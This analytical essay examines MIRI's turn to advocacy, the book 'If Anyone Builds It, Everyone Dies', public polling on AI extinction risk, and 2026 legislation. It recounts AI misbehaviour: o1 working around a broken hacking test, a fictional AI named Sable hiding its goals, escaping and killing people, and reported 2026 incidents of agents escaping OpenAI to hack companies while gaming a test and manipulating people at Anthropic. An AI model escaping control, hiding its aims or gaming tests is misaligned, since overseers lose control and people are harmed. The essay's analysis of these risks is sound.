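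Bourgon said MIRI made the change because it had become more pessimistic about a technical solution and because people outside the field had reacted to its warnings more sensibly than it expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

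MIRI also thought there was little time. It polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and their median forecast was nine years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. MIRI later wrote that making superintelligence safe could easily take several generations of researchers.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research program, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought research was what MIRI did best, and that government advisers and company leaders needed evidence-based technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. One reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical work. MIRI had far more experience with mathematics than with politics, but its skill at research was not a reason to continue if Bourgon was right that the research could not finish in time.

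If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant chips, move advanced AI work into a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who could order a shutdown. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely could also support this, since it would help with smaller accidents.

### The case for bluntness

MIRI set out its approach to public advocacy in a 2024 communications plan by Gretta Duleba, its communications manager. The stated objective was "Shut it Down". Duleba feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken any law until it was useless. She thought legislators would act strongly enough only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. She wanted to "shatter" the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider respectable, rather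 than just shift it.

Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic. She gave three reasons for ignoring them:

- Many other organizations already used a cautious message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.
- Audiences were tired of ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them.
- A softened message would not persuade anyone to take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted.

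The third reason is the strongest, because few people would support a worldwide ban to prevent a danger they had heard described as modest. But MIRI could be frank about its beliefs and still be wrong. Duleba accepted that some people might dismiss MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings. The risk to the wider movement is smaller while other groups stay cautious and remain in contact with those people.

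The plan's main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers, especially those on national security, and the general public. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky had preferred to reach only technology enthusiasts, because he needed programmers and donors and feared public hostility. Now he wanted a ban, and elected officials were more likely to pass one if voters asked for it. Duleba also wanted to keep talking to technical experts, because only they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard.

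Duleba's first priorities were a new website, a short book for general readers, and a long online reference for details the book would have to omit. MIRI decided not to organize protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. Duleba thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst abilities, it would be too late. She also did not want to make Yudkowsky more famous, and hoped to find another spokesperson.

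The work went slowly at first. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former teacher on the new team admitted that the team's output over the previous six months had been disappointing and blamed its strict standards of accuracy. The writer still thought credibility was important, even if respectability might be overrated.

### What the new strategy cost

In its 2024 year-end report, MIRI said it had enough money for just over two years and did not need a formal fundraiser. It was unsure whether the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for advocacy. A year later it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

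| Year | Spending | Reserves at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million (projected) | $10 million (projected, without new donations) |
| 2026 | About $8 million (middle estimate) | MIRI wanted to start the year with $16 million |

By then about seven people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full time on communications. That is a small staff for an organization trying to change the policy of every major government.

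One reader complained that the 2024 report contained almost nothing about what MIRI had done that year. A staff member replied that MIRI had mostly been hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects, and agreed that donors could reasonably wait. MIRI now had to judge its success by whether people changed their minds, and Duleba had already said that it was hard to measure how well articles, podcasts and interviews worked.

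### "The Problem"

MIRI's website dates "The Problem" to December 2024, but MIRI was still revising the essay a year later, after posting it on LessWrong in August 2025. The essay argues in five steps that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be wrong, that wrong goals would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent the catastrophe.

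In the second step, MIRI argues that companies will train AIs to be persistent because customers want AIs that can finish long projects. Such projects keep running into unexpected obstacles, so an AI that can finish one must keep adjusting its plans without giving up. In MIRI's view, having a goal means persisting in this way.

On the third step, MIRI compares training an AI with taming a tiger. A trainer can teach a tiger not to eat people, but this does not make the tiger share the trainer's wish to survive. If the trainer forgets to feed it, the training may fail. MIRI also warns that developers who reject AI systems for having dangerous thoughts may select systems that hide them.

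MIRI does not think a large, well-funded research program would solve the problem, because someone would have to pick out the few researchers who could recognize a fatal flaw from the many who had reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. In September 2025, MIRI also rejected the idea of letting one tightly controlled international project continue frontier AI development while banning all others. "By far the likeliest outcome of this is that we all die," it wrote. MIRI differs here from people who mainly fear a race between companies, since a single careful project would end that race.

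### The argument of the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will go. They consider human extinction an easy prediction, although they cannot say when or how it would happen.

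Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world and steer it, and machines can become better at both than people.
2. Companies grow AI systems through training and do not understand what results.
3. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks also teaches it to behave as if it wants things. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 model was taking a hacking test when the server it had to attack failed to start. It found a way to start the server itself, and had the server hand over the secret it was looking for.
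4. The AI will not want exactly what its makers trained it to want. Yudkowsky and Soares again compare training with evolution.
5. Almost nothing that such an AI might want would be best served by keeping people alive and free.
6. Humanity would lose a fight with it, perhaps to weapons that nobody today would believe possible.

In the last part of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will not learn to make a superintelligence safe in time. They think the task combines the difficulties of space probes, which engineers cannot repair by hand after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than their operators can react; and computer security, where attackers search for a system's rarest weaknesses. They also dismiss some of the industry's hopes, such as Elon Musk's idea that an AI that cares about truth would keep humans around because they are interesting.

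### What the extinction story is for

Three chapters in the middle of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The company runs Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to see if it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable realizes that it could pursue its own aims if it had more freedom, and hides this from the company. It later escapes, earns money, manipulates people and releases a virus that causes cancer. The survivors depend on AI for treatments and on robots for labor, until Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs them.

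Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to show that at least one path to extinction exists, not as a forecast, because they expect a real superintelligence to find a better method than any they could invent. The story also answers the question interviewers kept asking Yudkowsky in 2023 about how an AI would kill everyone. He described microscopic machines that would kill everyone in the same second. Sable relies mostly on hacking, money and disease, which readers can imagine more easily.

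A reader who finds every event in the story plausible still has to judge how likely the whole story is. If the AI's plan needs ten separate steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the plan succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever AI could try something else when a step failed. If it had five independent plans, each with a 35% chance, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. But the plans would not be fully independent, because people who caught the AI during the first might stop it from trying the others.

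### What it asks governments to do

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a worldwide ban on work toward superintelligence, with all the most powerful AI chips kept where international inspectors can monitor them. They suggest a very low limit of eight of the best chips from 2024 for anyone operating without supervision. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. As in the *TIME* article, they would have governments destroy an illegal datacenter by force as a last resort.

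The proposed limit is eight chips, and Galvanic's 200,000 are 25,000 times that. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, eight chips could do the same work after about 15 years (2^15 is roughly 33,000), so the ban has to cover research as well as hardware. Governments would then have to suppress ideas, which are far easier to copy and hide than chips.

MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website at the same time. The book's proposals therefore go much further than the off switch, which would only give governments the means to stop AI development.

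### What changed from the forum writing

The *New York Times* article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) describes the book as a "distilled, mass-market" version of an argument that Yudkowsky had long made to insiders. He and Soares left out almost all the mathematics, including Löb's theorem, decision theory and the log-odds of survival. They also say little about his old dispute with Hanson, because their argument does not require AI to leap ahead within hours.

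The book also simplifies the argument about human values. In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that losing a single value, such as boredom, could make the future worthless. Readers of the book need to accept only that an AI would have no strong reason to keep people alive. This is easier to explain to a general audience and avoids debate over what makes a future good.

The additions mostly concern real AI systems and disasters. Yudkowsky had no chatbots to cite in his early essays, but he and Soares could now describe o1 and Microsoft's Sydney. They compare AI companies with the makers of leaded gasoline and the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who also played down their risks. They also tell parables, including one about intelligent birds that care deeply about having the correct number of stones in their nests and assume that any other intelligent species would too.

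### Sales and endorsements

The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, which shows that many people bought it but not that they finished it or believed it. MIRI did not expect to make money from the book after paying for the publicity.

Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers in the world, all praised the book. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and a retired three-star general also endorsed it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he had failed to see as far ahead as the authors and that the least he could do was revise his views.

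These endorsements show that concern about AI crosses political lines, but the endorsers do not necessarily think extinction is nearly certain. Bernanke, for example, recommended the book as an account of the risks that AI "could pose".

### A title stronger than the argument

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that mattered about the book was whether its central claim was correct. Many reviewers accepted that AI could be dangerous but not that it would kill everyone. In *Book review*, Williams (2026) called the title hyperbolic, though Yudkowsky and Soares say in the book that they are not exaggerating.

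Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with melting ice is weaker than it looks. People can be sure ice will melt because they have seen it happen countless times and physicists have a well-tested theory of heat. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say there is no good theory of what training puts into an AI. That ignorance is a strong reason not to build a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to be sure what would happen if someone did.

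The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) pointed out that history contains false alarms as well as ignored warnings, and cited Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". His plan of January 2000 had allowed for nanotechnology to arrive as late as 2020, but that forecast failed too. The reviewer added that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

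Yudkowsky expected to put some readers off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. This defends stating his opinion plainly, but it doesn't answer critics such as Kraus, who thought he had not justified that opinion.

### Parables in place of evidence

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson (2026) thought that the book's extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence, and found only a "daisy chain" of thought experiments. Chilson also wrongly described Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that superintelligence is inevitable, since they wrote the book to persuade people to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues, who run a company that works on automating jobs with AI, likewise expected a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full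 of evidence.

As a parable, the story of the birds can show that a value may feel obvious to those who hold it and still mean nothing to anyone else, but it can't show that an AI trained on human writing will end up with values as strange as theirs. The example of o1 is better evidence because the model actually found its own way around an obstacle. But it was trying to complete the task it was given, so the example supports the claim about persistence more than the claim about wrong goals.

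Critics cannot fairly demand evidence from a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not say in the book which results from weaker systems would make them less confident.

### Present alignment methods

In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares were "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined hand-coded AI and doubted that neural networks had much potential, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The book is about neural networks, but Collier found that it reached the same conclusion as before. She thought training an AI on human writing might even help, because the writing contains human values and ways of thinking.

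A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how anyone built the AI. On this view, only a small fraction of possible capable minds are also kind, so building one would be hard even for engineers who understood every part of their machine, and harder still for those growing a system that nobody understands.

The reply explains why the conclusion survived, but it does not answer Collier's point about human writing. Training does not pick a capable mind at random, so the conclusion depends on which minds training tends to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in their online supplement, which answers objections chapter by chapter and was about 200,000 words long in draft. They argue, as Yudkowsky did in 2023, that an AI can learn to predict people without becoming like them.

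Kraus's suggestion that AI systems could help with alignment research is harder to dismiss now than when the book came out, because AI agents have since found training methods that reduce several known problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that those problems are not the ones that matter, and they may be right. Still, reviewers could reasonably expect the book itself to say more about the methods companies use, because few general readers will work through its long supplement.

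### Whether a halt could work

Scott Alexander also reviewed the book, and readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued about the treaty. One said that if nuclear weapons did not exist, the United States should try to get them first rather than trust any agreement, because another country might develop them in secret. Another pointed out that many serious people consider the race with China one of the main challenges of the next decade or two.

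MIRI answers that a country could control a bomb it built but not an artificial superintelligence (ASI), because, in MIRI's words, "the ASI has you". If so, a country that cheated on the treaty would be killing itself along with everyone else.

This works only if leaders believe it. Let p be the chance they give that superintelligence would kill everyone, G what they would gain if it did not, and L what they would lose if it did. Cheating looks worthwhile to them if

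(1 − p) × G > p × L

If leaders think extinction would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, they will cheat when they put the risk of extinction, p, below 1/11, or about 9%. A government that put the risk at 5% would race, while one that put it at 20% would hold back. The treaty can therefore work without leaders being nearly certain of doom, but they must trust the inspections, because a government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway gains little safety by holding back.

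### The first anniversary

On September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reviewed how the book had aged in the year since publication. They recalled that by March, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the ability to hack at the level of a national government in its Mythos model. AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they had reached the internet and were hacking other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people.

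The first of these claims fits the book's second step, since Anthropic does not appear to have intended to create the ability it then rushed to contain. But the surprise concerned the model's abilities rather than its goals.

Borrowing a phrase from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Yudkowsky and colleagues say the agents at OpenAI formed several secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer, chose leaders and made sacrifices for one another. METR's findings partly support this, since some agents did take risks for the group, but the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, a much narrower aim than "civilization" suggests.

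The incident resembles the beginning of the Sable story. In both, agents escaped a company's control while working on a task, exploited security holes and acted for some time before the public knew. The AI in the story then hides well enough to carry out its own plans for the world, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and people found out and stopped them. The year's events therefore made the story's opening look much more realistic than many readers had thought, but the rest still depends on the book's argument about goals.

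*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is one reader's account of being frightened far more by the news about the agents than by the book. The reader had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but not quite real, and the book left them "distinctly underwhelmed".

Soares continued to press the case in public, urging readers in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) to act immediately on the warning signs. The magazine that published the essay paired it with one by the technology critic Paris Marx, who doubted the danger. In October, Soares said he had not added to his retirement savings in a decade (Gioino, 2026). He thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left.

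That is a stronger claim than the title of his book, because the title is conditional. If he gives a 90% chance of extinction once someone builds a superintelligence, he must also think it at least 56% likely (0.5 / 0.9) that someone will build one within ten years. He must therefore think that governments will probably not do what he asks.

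## Whether the warnings moved the public and legislators

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, and a senator had proposed banning superintelligence. MIRI had been campaigning for a halt for more than two years, but this does not show that its campaign caused either.

People can also agree with the campaign to different degrees. They may worry about AI because of jobs or privacy without ever thinking about extinction, or take extinction seriously, as Hubinger does, without believing that doom is nearly certain. The polls show widespread general worry and common concern about extinction, but little sign that many people think doom is nearly certain.

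### Worry about AI in general

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The rise came soon after ChatGPT's release and two years before MIRI's book. Concern has kept rising only among adults under 30.

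In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The book came out during that year, but AI companies were also announcing enormous spending on data centers. By late September the figure was 53%, little changed after a summer of alarming news about AI agents.

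### Concern about extinction

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." It first asked five days after *TIME* published Yudkowsky's article (YouGov, 2023). It asked again that November (YouGov, 2023), in late 2024 (reported by MarketingProfs), and in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
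|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| November 27 – December 3, 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Concern fell after the publicity of 2023 and had mostly recovered before the book appeared, though the recovery may be smaller than it looks. Concern rose 6 points, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in the June poll, which had a margin of error of about 4 points. If March's margin was similar, the margin for the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is only slightly less than the rise.

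By September 2026 there was a political split that the average did not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The lack of change among conservatives is a problem for a campaign that wants a treaty to survive changes of government.

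"Concerned" is also a vague word. Someone may be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction because so many people would die, and someone who thinks extinction is quite likely may have stopped worrying. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were still concerned, so some of the worry may have little to do with AI.

### How the wording changes the answer

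Other polls asked about likelihood or risk and got very different results. They include Yahoo/YouGov (2025), The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Public First poll for *Politico*, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

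| Date | Pollster and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23–27, 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| May 29 – June 3, 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 13–15, 2026 | Public First, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
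| Published September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University, national sample of adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The figures in this table don't show a trend, because the survey questions were worded differently. The 53% came first and the 27% seven months later, but nothing suggests that half the worried public stopped worrying in between. People may take "destroy humanity" to mean a ruined civilization, whereas "go extinct" means that everybody is dead. The 73% is highest partly because respondents only had to be concerned about something that could *potentially* happen.

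The beliefs also seem to be shallow. Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues. About 2% did so and also thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI so highly therefore had some reason other than expecting extinction. Chatbot use is weaker evidence of shallow belief. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of the people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) asks how believing in possible extinction affects people who keep using AI. But using a chatbot does not contradict the belief, since one person's boycott would hardly change the risk.

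### Few signs of near-certainty

The closest thing to a count of high pessimists is the 17% of adults in the *Politico* poll who chose "almost certain", which would be about 45 million people. But the question was about the risk that AI *could* destroy humanity, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes these people as almost certain that it "could wipe us all out". Someone who is sure that AI could destroy humanity, but not that it will, might well choose that answer.

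None of these polls tested the belief that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone if a company built it with present methods. To test it, a pollster would have to ask what would happen in that case and offer probabilities as answers.

The policies people favor do not suggest that they are nearly certain of extinction either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped. People who thought continued development would kill everyone would presumably want it stopped, since slowing it would only delay the deaths.

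In September, Soares claimed only that a weaker version of his view had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. In this version, there is at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence.

### From a statement to a bill

In October 2025, five weeks after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The statement was much closer to what MIRI wanted than the 2023 one, which had called only for making the risk of extinction a global priority. But it listed economic obsolescence and loss of freedom as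 risks alongside extinction, and people could sign because of any of them.

The institute had also commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which just under two-thirds supported a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. A year later, only 48% of the *Politico* sample chose a pause and 31% preferred to continue, but respondents to that question had to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing. The institute's poll may be accurate, but its wording may have encouraged support for a pause.

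Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up a copy of the book in Congress in January 2026. This is good evidence that he thought it worth showing to colleagues, but he may have agreed with its argument before reading it.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont spoke about AI in the Senate on February 25, 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the Congressional Record). A month later, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed protections against AI. The draft bill's first finding was that experts and industry leaders had warned of "catastrophic consequences" (Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). In May he was still one of the few federal lawmakers taking up the "doomers'" cause, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from The Hill. He also wanted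 to cooperate with China on AI, while most members of both parties wanted to beat it.

On September 3 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would:

- permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence
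- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules
- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of this definition covers what many people call AGI, so the bill, which has not become law, would forbid systems much less capable than the ones Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about.

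Other legislators asked for less, including Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)).

### Trump's changing remarks

President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press's September report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. A *Politico* poll under way that day found that 60% of people who had voted for him saw at least a moderate risk.

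Three weeks later Trump announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

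He had gone from denying the danger to saying that it needed managing, but he is still far from supporting a ban. He had political reasons to soften his position. In October, a month before the midterm elections, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Other things that could have moved people

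The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July gave people a reason to worry about controlling AI that didn't depend on theory. The announcement of the September bill begins with "frightening" news stories about the technology companies (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But Sanders had already tried to slow AI in March, so the summer's events can explain only why he went further.

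Warnings then came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." He was worried about AI that improves itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

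Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 115 million views. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) recounts that more than two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Coxon clearly set off that week's reaction, but he cannot have prompted the bill, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier.

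People were also angry about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In April 2026, 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In October, about 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press's pollsters that the government must keep AI under human control, and about as many said it must protect workers. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (Political Wire, November 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

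Anger over jobs does not fully explain public concern about AI, since worries about jobs and extinction can evidently move separately. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of American workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry fell from 48% to 31%, yet concern about extinction rose in the last few months of that period. The two worries can also reinforce each other in politics, and Sanders's data center bill was designed to appeal to people who had either.

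### What would show that the book made a difference

A book alone cannot easily change the result of a national poll. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so a one-point shift means about 2.7 million people changing their minds, and few books on public affairs have that many readers. If MIRI had a large effect, it must have worked through other people, such as journalists, legislators' staff and researchers.

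An experiment could measure the direct effect. Researchers would give the book to a random half of a group of volunteers and survey everyone some months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* in a belief that a share *p* of people hold, each half needs about

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p = 27%, as in The Argument's poll, and d = 5 points, each half of the sample needs about 1,260 people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a similar test with news headlines in a 2025 study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as an existential threat made readers more worried about catastrophe, so messages of this general kind can work, at least briefly.

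The best evidence that the warnings moved legislators would be a record of someone changing position after a briefing, or a bill containing an idea peculiar to MIRI, such as its limit of eight unsupervised chips. A ban or a treaty is not distinctive enough to show MIRI's influence, since ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want them too. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner who used to think governments hopeless writes that the endorsements for the book make it easier to get officials' attention. The campaigner also mentions the 2023 statement and Hinton's Nobel Prize. This first-hand account is plausible, but campaigners are not neutral judges of what works.

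MIRI's largest influence may have been its earlier, less visible effect on people who now work in AI. Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon within hours, worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Duncan, a software engineer and a severe critic of the rationalist community around LessWrong, argues that its alumni staff the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that pay for safety work. If so, the warnings from laboratory staff are not entirely independent of MIRI, because some of the staff got their fears from arguments that Yudkowsky had been making for twenty years. I give this influence more weight than the book, but nobody has traced how Coxon or most of his colleagues came to their views.

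### The charge that extinction talk distracts

Many critics of the AI industry reject these warnings. The technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that plays up the companies' products and downplays more ordinary harms. The audience at one of Marx's book talks laughed when Wennerberg asked why the people who fear extinction and the people who protest against data centers have so little to do with each other.

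In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and argued that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps AI developers escape responsibility for systems that already harm marginalized people and concentrate power.

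Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are the best available test of the claim that warnings about existential threats distract from immediate harms, and they count against it. Reading headlines about existential threats did not make people less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation, which already worried them more. But the experiments measured individual opinions, not how legislatures divide their limited time. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence may well spend less time on biased hiring software.

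The two camps also agree on more than their tone suggests. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of trying to build AGI. A government that followed their advice would have ended most of the work that MIRI opposes.

### The charge that it is advertising

A company that warns its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Musk dismissed the reaction to Coxon's resignation as a "psy-op", although he runs an AI company and had signed the 2023 pause letter.

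Coxon pointed out that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. That is strong evidence that he meant his warning, but weaker evidence that executives meant theirs, since they kept their shares and went on building AI. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Some people apparently believe the warnings without trusting the executives who give them, since 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in AI leaders.

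The charge fits MIRI badly, since it sells no AI and wants governments to outlaw superintelligence. A subtler version does apply to it: whatever the speaker intended, investors may hear only that superintelligence is close and immensely powerful. Yudkowsky's early writing helped interest some future founders of AI companies in the field. The warning could have these bad effects and still be true.

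### The charge that it is a religion

Duncan describes how nearly five hundred people gathered in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025 to celebrate Secular Solstice, the rationalists' main holiday. A choir sang and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, who has called himself something like a "village priest", told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Duncan thinks the public should know about this community before trusting the people who came out of it.

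Wennerberg suspects that some of them enjoy the apocalypse. He points to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose preferred future ends with people drinking champagne while they wait for a superintelligence to take over in 2040. The group considers never building one unrealistic and describes that future in a few short paragraphs. He sees both the hopeful ending and the terrible one as fantasies about a final day.

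That criticism fits people who want a superintelligence eventually, including the young Yudkowsky, who wrote about the Singularity in openly religious terms. It is harder to apply to a demand that governments ban the technology and life go on much as before.

The resemblance to religion also doesn't show whether the prediction is true, since people held vigils about the real threat of nuclear war too. But ritual and friendship can make it harder to doubt the prediction. A person whose colleagues, housemates and holidays all belong to one community has a lot to lose by deciding that it is wrong, which is a reason to check its arguments with people outside it.
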